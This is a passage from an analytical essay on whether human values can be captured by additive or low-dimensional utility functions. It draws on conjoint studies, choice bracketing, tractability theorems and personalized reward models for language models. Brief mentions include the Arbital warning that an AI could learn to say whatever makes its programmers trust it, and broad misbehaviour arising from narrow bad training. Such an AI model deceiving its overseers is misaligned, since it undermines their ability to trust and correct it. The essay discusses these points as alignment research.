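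In conjoint analysis, market researchers describe products by lists of attributes, ask people to rate or choose between them, and estimate how much each attribute affects their answers. The textbook *Stated Choice Methods* (Louviere, Hensher and Swait, 2000) gives a rule of thumb that the effects of individual attributes typically account for 70% to 90% of the variance a model explains, interactions between pairs of attributes for 5% to 15%, and interactions among three or more attributes for the rest.

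Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, found an even larger share for single effects. Ten male engineering or business students at the University of Michigan, who had all been thinking seriously about finding a job, judged 27 hypothetical offers covering every combination of three salaries, three cities (Boston, Cleveland and Tulsa) and three types of work. The students rated each offer from 0 to 100. They also gave each one a utility through a standard gamble, presented as a realistic choice between taking the offer now and turning it down for a chance of the best job, at the risk of having to take the worst. Single effects accounted for 99.2% of the systematic variance in the ratings and 98.8% in the utilities.

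Fischer had expected the gambles to reveal interactions. In a casual survey, most people preferred a coin toss between "$5,000 and a rusty hubcap" and "$10 and a 1973 Volvo" to a toss between "$5,000 and a 1973 Volvo" and "$10 and a rusty hubcap". The first toss guarantees them something valuable, so they were treating money and the car as substitutes. The job offers showed almost no such interaction, though Fischer warned that real offers, or a different type of decision, might have given another result.

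The percentages describe the ten students on average, so they would not show interactions that went in opposite directions for different people. But Fischer also built an additive model for each student, and these models were nearly as accurate as the inconsistency in the students' own ratings allowed. The median student's ratings differed from the model's by an average of 7 points, while students' two ratings of the same offer differed by an average of 6.

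Fischer could look for interactions because the students judged every combination. Many conjoint studies can't afford to do this, and the combinations they leave out can hide an interaction completely. Suppose a researcher asks the home-chooser about only four of the eight outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Country house, car and rail pass | 8.5 |
| Country house, neither | 0 |
| City flat, car only | 4 |
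| City flat, rail pass only | 6 |

This is a standard balanced design, in which each level of each attribute appears twice. An additive formula with effects of −0.75 for the country, +3.25 for the car and +5.25 for the pass fits all four utilities exactly, so it explains 100% of the variance in the sample. But it makes the pass look more valuable than the car. Over all eight outcomes, the pass adds 1.75 on average and the car adds 4.25. The formula overestimates the pass's effect by 3.5, half of the interaction between the car and the country house, because in this sample the person has a pass exactly when they have both of those or neither. It also predicts a utility of 9.25 for the city flat with both a car and a pass, but the true utility is 6.5.

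Beccacece, Borgonovo and colleagues (2013), in *Elicitation of Multiattribute Value Functions through High Dimensional Model Representations*, looked for interactions without assuming a particular formula. They recruited 65 students at Bocconi University in Milan and kept the data from 52 after checking for consistency. Each student priced 26 mobile-phone packages by repeatedly choosing between a package and a sum of money. The packages differed in minutes, messages and whether they included a "special number" that the student could call without limit. To encourage honest answers, each student had a 10% chance of having one of their choices carried out.

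The analysis splits the prices into parts. The effect of minutes is the average price at each number of minutes, less the overall average, and the effect of messages is calculated in the same way. Whatever these two effects don't explain is interaction. For the average student, the parts had these shares of the variance:

| | Minutes alone | Messages alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the special number | 72.3% | 18.4% | 9.3% |
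| With the special number | 64.6% | 20.6% | 14.8% |

Beccacece and colleagues think the interaction grows because free calls to one number partly replace the minutes in the package. There is little sign of this in the average prices. If free calls replaced minutes, extra minutes should add less to the price when the package includes the special number. With 200 messages, going from 200 to 1,500 minutes adds €12.88 with the special number and €12.64 without it. Minutes and messages hardly interact at the ends of their ranges either. Without the special number, the four extreme packages give an interaction of 31.96 − 26.31 − 18.88 + 13.67 = €0.44.

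Beccacece and colleagues report highly non-additive values for individuals, but the individual answers were erratic. For example, 42% of the students put a lower price on a package with 1,500 minutes than on one with 1,200, when both included 800 messages and no special number. When the students priced four of the packages a second time, the differences between their first and second answers had an average standard deviation of €8.60, while average prices in the study ran from about €14 to €38. The analysis draws a surface through the answers, so an error in one of them can look like an interaction. Individuals' preferences probably interact more than the average prices suggest but less than the individual results do.

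### Ratings and moral dilemmas

Larger data sets make it easier to separate interactions from noise. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey, people around the world made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) compared two models of these decisions. In the simple model, the value of sparing each side was a sum of weights for the characters and circumstances. The other was a neural network that could represent almost any interaction, and it predicted people's decisions better. The researchers then used the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed most to identify terms missing from the simple model, and added them. Some of these terms were interactions, for instance between who was on the road and whether they were crossing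 legally. After several rounds, the simple model with a limited number of extra terms predicted about as well as the network and was still possible to interpret.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how people turn scores on separate criteria into an overall score. They assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Their method fits a function of this kind to the data and penalises it for departing from a weighted sum. It sets the size of the penalty by testing how well each version predicts ratings left out of the fitting. They applied it to Tripadvisor, where guests rate features of a hotel, such as its rooms and location, as well as their whole stay. It reduced the avoidable part of the error by up to 69% compared with ordinary weighted sums. The improvement was small relative to the noise in the ratings, so predictions of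 any one guest's score got only slightly better.

Some of that 69% may not come from interactions. A weighted sum gives every extra star for cleanliness the same value, and a curve for cleanliness alone could correct that, as with the diminishing returns to air. In a study of kidney allocation by Keswani and colleagues (2025), which Kitch and Shah cite, half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules to decide which patients should have priority. These rules need not be interactions either, because a threshold can apply to a single attribute.

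Kitch and Shah also prove that additive models can fail badly in the worst case. For some functions that never decrease as a criterion improves, even an additive model that includes some interactions has an error within a constant factor of the error from random guessing. The hotel ratings were evidently not such a case.

### The case for additive models

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for adding things up in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights nobody has optimised. The weights may all be equal, or even random as long as each has the right sign. In one of Dawes's examples, judges used information about graduate students at the University of Illinois to predict their grades. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while a sum that gave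 every piece of information equal weight had a correlation of 0.60.

Dawes's explanation was that people are good at picking out what matters and knowing whether more or less of it is better, but bad at combining the information. A formula can do the combining, and its exact weights often make little difference. In Fischer's simulations, for example, totals calculated with equal weights still correlated at between 0.85 and 0.89 with the true totals when the most important attribute had nine times the weight of the least important.

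Additive models can also closely approximate some functions with interactions. Yntema and Torgerson (1961) built a function entirely from products of pairs of attributes, and an additive approximation accounted for 94% of its variance. Fischer tested a similar function, which added the products of all pairs to the attributes themselves, on 1,000 randomly generated options. The additive approximation had a correlation of 0.96 with the true values for three attributes and 0.99 for nine.

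But Fischer concluded that people had read too much into Yntema and Torgerson's example. When a single product of all the attributes replaced the products of pairs, the additive approximation's correlation with the function was 0.68 for six attributes and 0.48 for nine, so with nine it explained less than a quarter of the variance. More of each attribute was always better in this function too, so knowing which direction is better isn't always enough for an additive approximation to work well.

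An additive model can also explain much of the variance and still rank the wrong option first. In the housing table, the best additive fit gives −0.5 for the country, +4.25 for the car and +1.75 for the pass, and explains about 62% of the variance. The interaction between the car and the country house accounts for most of the rest. This fit ranks the city flat with a car and a pass first, but that option's true utility is 6.5, which is third, behind the country house with both (8.5) and the country house with only a car (8).

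Dawes's evidence is mostly about prediction, where a model's score depends on all the cases it is applied to. Someone who follows a model's recommendation gets only the outcome the model ranks first, so an error about that outcome harms them a lot even if the model is accurate about all the others.

We can calculate how much protection a good fit provides. Suppose there are N outcomes whose utilities have a standard deviation of s, and an additive fit leaves a share q of the variance unexplained. The squared errors then add up to N × q × s². To recommend the wrong outcome, the fit has to overrate that outcome or underrate the best one, and its errors on these two must together be at least as large as the loss. It follows that

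loss ≤ s × √(2Nq).

In Fischer's ratings of 27 job offers, 0.8% of the variance was unexplained, so the loss can't exceed about two thirds of a standard deviation. With 3,125 health states and the same percentage unexplained, the limit is about seven standard deviations, which is too high to be useful. The errors are unlikely to be concentrated on the two outcomes that matter most, but in a large table the percentage of variance explained isn't enough to rule that out.

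### Deciding one thing at a time

In the studies described so far, people judged whole outcomes. In ordinary life they usually decide one thing at a time, which may make their preferences look more additive than they are. Psychologists and economists call it narrow bracketing when a person makes each choice as if it were the only one, and broad bracketing when the person considers the choices together.

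Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the difference in 1981 with two simultaneous choices:

- Either a sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (B).
- Either a sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (D).

Most people (73%) chose A and D, which together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the two combinations directly, everyone chose the better one.

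This shows that people don't bracket broadly, but not what they do instead. To find out, Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, ran experiments on investing under risk (99 subjects), dividing money between other people (102 subjects), and shopping for fictitious goods. Each decision had several parts. Subjects chose how to spend a budget in each part, but only the total across the parts affected the payoff. In the shopping experiment, Ellis and Freeman also set the rule that turned goods into money, so they knew what each subject should be trying to maximise.

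A narrow bracketer has to prefer what they chose in each part to everything else they could have chosen in that part. A broad bracketer has to prefer their total to every other total they could have reached. In each experiment, between 40% and 43% of subjects passed the test for narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 16% passed the test for broad bracketing. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* then adjusts for how precise each model's predictions are, since a vague model is easier to satisfy. After the adjustment, narrow bracketing best describes 74% of subjects, broad bracketing 13%, and a mixture of the two 6%. Subjects can be among the 74% without fitting narrow bracketing closely, because the percentage only compares models. In an earlier draft, Ellis and Freeman (2020) reported that between 45% and 57% of subjects passed neither test.

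If preferences are additive across choices, bracketing makes no difference, because the best option in each choice is also best overall. If they aren't, bracketing can hide the interactions. Suppose the home-chooser can have any combination of home, car and pass, but makes each choice as if the rest would stay as it is in the bare city flat. They choose the city over the country (3 against 0), a car over no car (4 against 3) and a pass over no pass (6 against 3). This leaves them with 6.5, when they could have had 8.5 in the country. An additive function would explain all three choices, and an observer would have no reason to suspect that the person would have been happier in the country.

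### Camara's theorems

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara argues that people with many decisions to make can hardly avoid something like narrow bracketing, even though it looks like a mistake. Camara considers someone who makes n separate choices, each from a list of k options with uncertain results. The lists have only n × k entries in total, but the options can be combined in kⁿ ways. A way of choosing is "rational" in Camara's sense if it always maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function. It is "tractable" if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the combined length of the lists. This standard is lenient, because it rules out only what computers are also thought to be unable to do in a reasonable time.

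Camara first assumes that the attributes are interchangeable, as income from one investment is with income from another. Under this assumption, if P ≠ NP, a person whose choices are both rational and tractable must have an additive utility function. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. A person with an additive utility function makes the same choices as a narrow bracketer.

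The proof turns a hard puzzle into a problem of choosing lottery tickets. The puzzle gives a list of statements, such as "A or B" and "not A or C", and the goal is to declare each letter true or false so that as many statements as possible are true. If P ≠ NP, no method solves every puzzle of this kind in a reasonable time. Suppose someone can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so their utility is 1 if they get any fruit and 0 if they get none. For each letter, they choose one of two lottery tickets, "true" or "false". A draw then picks one of the statements at random, and a ticket pays a piece of fruit if its choice makes that statement true. The person therefore gets fruit exactly when their choices make the drawn statement true, and their expected utility is the share of all the statements that their choices make true. Anyone who could always choose the best tickets could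 also solve the puzzle. Camara shows that a similar construction works for every non-additive utility function with interchangeable attributes.

The result implies that an investor who cares only about total income must either be indifferent to risk or sometimes fail to maximise expected utility. This is because the only additive functions of total income are straight lines.

When the attributes aren't interchangeable, some interactions are possible. Camara's example is a consumer who chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and winter coats. Sunscreen and coats don't interact directly, but being able to buy sunscreen may affect where the consumer wants to live, and so whether they need a coat. The consumer can work out the best purchases for each location, one product at a time, and then choose the location. Camara calls this approach dynamic choice bracketing. With five locations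 and twenty products to buy or not buy, it takes 100 small comparisons instead of comparing 5,242,880 complete plans.

To define how many interactions are allowed, Camara draws a diagram with a dot for each attribute and a line between any two that interact. The diagram's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all joined to each other, that we can produce by deleting dots and merging dots that share a line. Assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, Camara proves that rational and tractable choice requires this number to grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of attributes. Conversely, if it grows that slowly and individual utilities are easy to compute, dynamic choice bracketing can find the best combination on these menus in a reasonable time. In the sunscreen example, every line runs to the location, so the number stays the same however many products there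 are. If every product interacted with every other, it would equal the number of attributes and so grow much faster than the logarithmic limit.

The last theorem concerns someone whose real goals have too many interactions to meet this condition. For many such goals, Camara proves that a person's choices can have any two of these properties but not all three:

- They are rational, in the sense of maximising the expected value of some utility function.
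- They are tractable.
- They are approximately optimal, meaning that they always achieve at least some fixed share of the best possible result.

Suppose a person values the total of d payments at its square root, and chooses between two tickets for each payment. The "together" tickets each pay 1 with probability 2/(d + 2), and either all of them pay or none do. The "spread" tickets each pay 1 with probability 1/(d + 2), and at most one of them pays. Someone who judges each payment separately takes the "together" tickets, because each is twice as likely to pay. With 100 payments, the "together" tickets have an expected value of (2/102) × √100, or about 0.20, while the "spread" tickets have an expected value of 100/102, or about 0.98. With 10,000 payments, the "together" tickets are worth only about 2% as much as the "spread" tickets.

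A simple method that does much better is to make the choices in order, each time taking account of the choices already made and assuming the remaining ones will add nothing. If the goal has diminishing returns and more is never worse, this guarantees at least half of the best possible result. But no continuous utility function fits all the choices a person makes this way, so an economist watching would call the person irrational.

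These theorems describe how the work grows as decisions multiply. They don't apply to any single menu because, as Camara points out, a tractable procedure could memorise the right answer to one. They don't stop the home-chooser from considering all eight outcomes. The results also depend on uncertainty. Camara contrasts them with a finding by Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) about shoppers who face budgets but no risk. If any utility function fits a finite record of such a shopper's purchases, a tractable one does too.

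In a later article, *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers two common objections. The first is that people aren't computers. Camara replies that the argument requires only that people can't quickly solve problems thought to be fundamentally hard, and that if someone could, we could use their choices to solve those problems. The second is that computer scientists judge a method by its worst case, while most real decisions may be easy. Camara agrees that it can be sensible to find the best option 99% of the time and settle for less otherwise, but faults the standard definition of rationality for requiring the best option every time. If people maximise only most of the time, though, the theorems don't imply that they bracket, so the evidence that they do has to come from experiments like Ellis and Freeman's.

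### Inferring utility from choices

Someone who infers a utility function from behaviour usually assumes that the behaviour roughly maximises it. But if people bracket, considering each choice separately, an additive function may fit their choices well and still misdescribe what they want. Camara's last theorem also raises the possibility that people who pursue a complicated goal reasonably well make choices that fit no utility function. Even choices that fit one perfectly may serve people badly by their own standards.

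One remedy is to ask about whole outcomes, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the combined gambles. The health surveys and Fischer's job offers also do this, so if any interactions in Dolan's formula are missing from people's answers, it can't be merely because they considered mobility and pain on separate occasions. But outcomes with many attributes are hard to judge. Fischer cites evidence that people then judge by only a few of the attributes, and that their random errors increase as they try to consider more. An attribute that someone ignores can't interact with anything in their answers. Three-attribute studies, the easiest to do well, may therefore be a poor guide to preferences over thirty attributes.

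The difficulty of a choice can also look like an interaction. In *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, Swait and Adamowicz (1999) use a model in which the probability of choosing an option with value V is proportional to exp(μV). Here μ measures the person's ability to choose. It rises with effort and falls as the choice gets more complex, and at zero the person chooses at random. Suppose one option's value is 2 higher than another's. With μ = 1, a person picks the better option 88% of the time. If a more complicated description of the same options lowers μ to 0.25, they pick it only 62% of the time. An analyst who assumed that μ was still 1 would conclude that the difference in value had shrunk from 2 to 0.5, and might attribute this to an interaction with whatever made the description more complicated. Swait and Adamowicz applied their model to several data sets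 and found that ignoring complexity significantly biases estimates of people's preferences.

Observers can make up for some of this if they know what the goods are for. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum asked 480 people online to read about someone choosing between two bundles of goods and then say which of two new bundles that person should take. In some stories the goods were complements, like bicycle wheels and frames, where extra wheels are useless without another frame. In others they were substitutes, like two brands of cherry soda. In a third group they fell in between, like days on a beach and days on a cruise, where a mixture is best but more of either still helps.

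The participants clearly treated complements differently from other goods. In three of the four stories about complements, their answers correlated at 0.86 or 0.87 with a model in which the goods are useful only in fixed proportions, and at 0.41 or less with an additive model. They didn't distinguish the in-between goods from substitutes. A crude rule of matching the proportions in the first choice predicted their answers about complements roughly as well as the utility model did, so they may not have been reasoning about utility. Bergen and colleagues also specified in their model which kind of interaction applied in each story. For bicycles, that information is common knowledge. But the home-chooser's love of the country and dislike of being stranded there are personal, so an observer would have to learn about them from the person.

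## Whether a few underlying dimensions could be enough

An observer could learn a person's preferences much faster if a few underlying concerns explained most of them. If someone judged homes, jobs and holidays by comfort, company and freedom, three weights would predict many choices the observer had never asked about. Whether that would also make the utility function easy to write down depends on what we are counting when we say "a few".

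### Four measures of complexity

People use words like "dimension" and "complexity" for at least four quantities:

- The number of attributes.
- Effective dimension, the number of underlying factors needed to predict preferences well.
- The highest order of interaction, which is 1 for an additive function, 2 if only pairs of attributes interact, and so on.
- Description length, the amount of data needed to state the function. More exactly, it is the length of the shortest computer program that calculates it, also called Kolmogorov or algorithmic complexity.

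A function can be low on one of these and high on another. In these examples, a factor is a weighted sum of attributes:

| What the person cares about | Attributes | Factors | Highest order | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty yes-or-no features, each worth its own fixed amount | 30 | 1 | 1 | Thirty numbers |
| Whether an odd number of thirty switches are on | 30 | 1 | 30 | One sentence |
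| Thirty rooms, each losing utility with the square of its distance from 20°C | 30 | 30 | 1 | One sentence |
| Which of 10,000 songs is playing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 numbers |

Flipping any one switch reverses the effect of all the others, which is the worst possible interaction, yet a child could learn the rule. Someone still has to supply 10,000 numbers for the songs, even though the songs don't interact at all.

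Effective dimension is the hardest of the four to define. If anything can be a factor, then utility itself is one, and every function has an effective dimension of 1. Requiring factors to be weighted sums doesn't entirely solve this. In the home-life example, we could count 4 for the country, 2 for a car and 1 for a rail pass. Each of the eight outcomes then has a different total from 0 to 7, so utility depends on a single factor. But the rule that converts totals to utilities still has to list all eight utilities. A low effective dimension saves work only if the factors are easy to recognise and utility depends on them in a simple way.

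### The complexity-of-value thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, has long argued that human values are complex. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, states this as a claim about description length. For an AI system to do the right things without consulting humans any further, its utility function would have to contain a large amount of data, and any simple goal would almost certainly be wrong.

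The main evidence against a few dimensions being enough is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Shortening the list by treating some items as means to others can leave out things people value. For example, freedom tends to make people happier, but an agent that wanted only happiness would add freedom only while it had no better way to increase happiness. With enough power, it might instead produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who thinks something would be missing from that world wants more than happiness.

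Arbital also argues that we should expect attempts to reduce human values to a neat principle to fail, because fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990 bytes. This counting argument is weaker than the argument from Frankena's list because it applies to strings picked at random, and human values have causes in evolution and culture that could have given them a pattern.

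The thesis is only that Frankena's list won't fit on one page of code. The entry's example is an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes, about the length of 170 English words. A table for thirty yes-or-no attributes, at one byte per outcome, would be a million times longer. Human values could therefore be far too complicated for a slogan and still fit in a book. In that case, Yudkowsky would be right, but the curse of dimensionality would not be the obstacle to specifying them.

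A short instruction to learn what people want, which Arbital calls a "meta" solution, doesn't count against the thesis. Neither does a short program that would take too much computation or be too cruel to run, such as one that replays evolution many times until something like humanity appears.

Factual reasoning has a simple core, roughly "prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence", which is why brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later work out general relativity. If values have no such core, as the thesis holds, a system that answers moral problems A, B and C well may still get D wrong.

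### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, argues more hopefully that machines can learn human values, but only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a few channels. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is a good sign, because lossy compression of motivation would produce it.

The post supports this with a theorem from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a learner that watches an expert, such as a driver, because they doubted that they could write down a reward function for driving well, even though they could drive. Each situation has k features scored from 0 to 1, such as whether the car has just hit another one. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights the learner doesn't know, and a reward t steps in the future counts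 for γᵗ as much as one now. The learner works out the expert's average total for each feature and finds a way of behaving that produces nearly the same totals. It then earns nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner falls short of the expert by no more than ε if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

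| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (looking about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 (about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, but that a bottleneck would reduce the number by a factor of about 200. The arithmetic is right (the factor is 177), but the conclusion doesn't follow, because Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations are enough, not that fewer would fail.

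In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire prove a similar guarantee that needs fewer demonstrations, because k appears only inside the logarithm. The sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so errors don't accumulate across features, and it is enough to keep the largest error on any single feature small. Going from 10 features to 1,000 then raises the number of demonstrations by 77%, instead of multiplying it by 177. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis covers Abbeel and Ng's method.

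The post also treats ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. But total reward can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 or 100 here, so the tolerance is 1% or 0.1% of the maximum. With a true 10% tolerance, and ignoring other sources of error, Syed and Schapire's formula gives about 19,000 driving demonstrations for a thousand features, which is a lot but not prohibitive.

Learning is so easy in both theorems because the learner is given the list of features. It is much harder to tell whether someone has been treated with respect than whether one car has hit another. If most of the difficulty of specifying human values lies in defining the features, the theorems don't address it. They also guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as the expert in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng note that their method may never recover the expert's reward function, so what it learns may not show what the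 expert would want in a different environment.

### Pointing to goodness without describing it

Another argument for low-dimensional values comes from language models. Training a model to do one bad thing, such as writing faulty code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* points out that often only one or a few directions in the model's internal state control this behaviour. A direction is a pattern across the thousands of numbers the model computes at each step. If one direction separates good behaviour from bad, perhaps a few dimensions are enough to describe goodness.

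Another commenter objects that models probably have only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but that doesn't mean we could explain elephants with a single number to an alien who had never heard of them. The direction is useful to the model because the rest of the network already contains information about elephants. Similarly, a direction for goodness points to a concept stored elsewhere, and we can infer almost nothing about that concept's description length from the direction's existence.

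I think this objection is correct, and the first commenter largely accepted it, but offered an upper limit instead.

A language model with eight billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits everything it has learned, including what it has learned about human values, into eight gigabytes. A utility table with one byte per outcome could cover only thirty-two yes-or-no attributes in the same space. Language models can judge outcomes that differ in far more ways than that, so if their judgments are reasonably accurate, human values can be described much more compactly than an arbitrary table.

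The human genome sets a similar limit, since it holds less than one gigabyte. One question about *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* is whether this contradicts the complexity-of-value thesis, if the inborn sources of human values are only tens or hundreds of things like a rough face detector. It doesn't seem to, because a hundred face detectors would still take more than a page of code. The genome also limits only what is inborn, and another commenter on the bottleneck post argues that a brain with simple built-in rewards can learn complicated values from a complicated life.

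### Splitting preferences into components

Researchers have also looked for low dimension in people's choices between answers from language models. A reward model typically converts each answer into a list of a few thousand numbers, called an embedding, and takes a weighted sum of them as the score. A factored reward model instead learns K component scores, r₁ to r_K, that everyone shares, and gives each person u their own weights:

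score for person u = w_u1 r₁ + w_u2 r₂ + … + w_uK r_K.

If K is small, a few answers from a new person should be enough to find their weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses this formula, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several related methods.

One test in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used PRISM, a collection of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with language models. For people whose data was not used to learn the components, the factored model picked the preferred answer 71% of the time, after about four examples from each person. A single model for everyone was right 61% of the time.

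But the software released with LoRe contained an error. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the software stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. Once they fixed this, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. They report that the LoRe team, in private correspondence, attributed the difference from the published figures to this error.

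Eldagla and colleagues then built a model that splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They fitted it to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a similar collection from five countries. On Community Alignment, it predicted about 67% of choices correctly, compared with 64% for the original reward model. The improvement came entirely from the shared part, and deleting the personal parts made no measurable difference. For 60 new people, the shared part alone did as well as before. Adjusting it to the individual never helped, and with only five examples per person it made predictions slightly worse.

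The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. When the researchers planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. It could still have missed tastes that are weaker or that the embedding doesn't represent well. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also criticises earlier factored models for estimating each person's weights in isolation and ignoring how uncertain the estimates are.

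The data may contain few choices that depend on personal taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs answers of equal general quality, one of which suits a particular user better, and finds that leading reward models often fail to pick that one.

The number of components in these models measures how people differ from one another. If everybody had the same utility function, one component would be enough, however complicated that function was. We therefore can't conclude that human values have an effective dimension of 1. The shared part of Eldagla and colleagues' model is a list of 4,096 weights, applied to numbers computed by a network with eight billion weights.

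Other work finds more components. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, took 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and subtracted the embedding of each rejected answer from that of the chosen one. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. Reweighting the top 100 directions, using five examples of a particular taste, raised average accuracy from 71% to 90% on one benchmark with a small model. Using more than 100 directions brought no further improvement.

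These results are less impressive than they look, partly because the "users" were categories such as humour and scientific rigour, not people. A hundred random directions reached 85%, so much of the gain came from having many directions to reweight, regardless of which ones they were. The mathematical argument for the method also fails. It assumes that the differences average to zero, which removes most of the information about which answer people chose. With the signs corrected, the argument supports using the directions that vary least.

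Some researchers look for components that people can name. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 human raters could explain their preferences with 21 categories or choose "other reasons", which they did only 8% of the time. The same categories were useful in every topic. *From Weights to Words* (2026) finds small sets of nameable dimensions in four domains that capture much of the variation among the options, though options can vary in ways nobody cares about. Outside AI, *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) tested its models on people whose data had not been used to fit them, and found that people judging faces share the same dimensions but weight them differently.

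There is fair evidence that people share a modest number of broad concerns, but the evidence that models can apply them to new material is more mixed. The shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues learned from PRISM did worse on Community Alignment than the original reward model. Naming a few concerns also doesn't make the specification short, because someone still has to define what counts as humour or rigour in each case.

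### What ordinary comparisons leave out

Most of these studies measure success by how often a model picks the preferred of two ordinary answers. Such tests can't detect a dimension that never varies in the data. Every home that the home-chooser considers has breathable air, so air explains none of the variation in their choices. A model would predict those choices equally well whether it gave air no value or enormous value.

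Dimensions that rarely vary are almost as hard to detect. Suppose a consideration as serious as whether somebody dies decides one comparison in 10,000. Eldagla and colleagues tested their PRISM model on 15,754 comparisons, so one or two would depend on that consideration. A model that got every such case wrong would lose about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, while the gain they measured on Community Alignment varied by about 0.4 points between runs.

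Two dimensions can also look like one because they usually occur together. Eldagla and colleagues made directions for eleven named concepts and found that these amounted to only about 3.5 independent directions. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical. Treating those two as one may summarize a language model's ordinary answers reasonably well, but they could still diverge in unusual answers.

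Abbeel and Ng allow for the possibility that the listed features miss part of the reward, but their guarantee then weakens in proportion to the largest amount missing in any situation, however rare. That amount can be large even when the features are highly accurate on average.

Asking people about strange situations would help only up to a point. In a discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter notes that different life experiences would give a person different values. Someone asked to judge a world unlike any they have known may form a new preference rather than report an existing one.

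### Whether a language model counts as a specification

A language model could supply the features that the theorems assume. If we fix a model's weights, a question ("How good is this outcome, from 0 to 100?") and a rule for reading the answer, the combination assigns a number to every outcome that anyone can describe to the model. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines a specification as something that would determine the desired behaviour in theory, even if nobody could compute it in practice. By that standard, this combination fully specifies a utility function, though whether it is the right one is an open question.

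There is a good case for taking the idea seriously. Arbital compares writing a definition of worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a rule that recognises cats in pictures, which it calls impossible. But neural networks learned to recognise cats from examples. The comparison suggests that values are too complex to write out by hand, though it leaves open that a model could learn them. Such a model would be consistent with the complexity-of-value thesis, because its weights would contain a great deal of data.

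Language models also learn from more than choices, because the human writing they are trained on uses words like "cruel" and "fair" in a wide range of contexts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a utility function fitted to preferences misses what those values mean. The paper suggests learning evaluative concepts and treating them as inputs to decisions. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* reports that AI agents whose representations of the world resemble people's are better placed to learn human values safely, across ten aspects of those values, including honesty and fairness.

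However, a utility function has to give each outcome one number, while a language model scores descriptions of outcomes. If two accurate descriptions of the same outcome get different scores, the model hasn't specified a utility for it. Eldagla and colleagues found a related problem when they had two language models write examples of the same concepts. For "repetition", the two sets produced directions with little in common, about 104° apart, although both sets looked correct.

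Good answers are also limited evidence about unchecked cases. Arbital warns that an AI system that gives surprisingly good moral answers may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* also points out that many different goals fit the same human actions, so someone has to decide how to infer what people want from what they did or wrote.

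Finally, a utility function describes one person's preferences, while a language model learns from millions of people. We could use the model to predict that a car is usually worth more in the country than in the city, which would spare the home-chooser some questions. But we would still have to ask whether this person prefers the country house with only a car or the city flat with only a rail pass. Like the train enthusiast, they could agree that a car is worth more in the country and still choose the flat.

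## Making decisions with a partly specified utility function

If the home-chooser says they prefer the country house with only a car to the city flat with only a rail pass, that is enough to choose between those two homes, even if the utility of each is unknown. A choice depends only on how the available options compare, so it takes much less information than specifying the full utility function.

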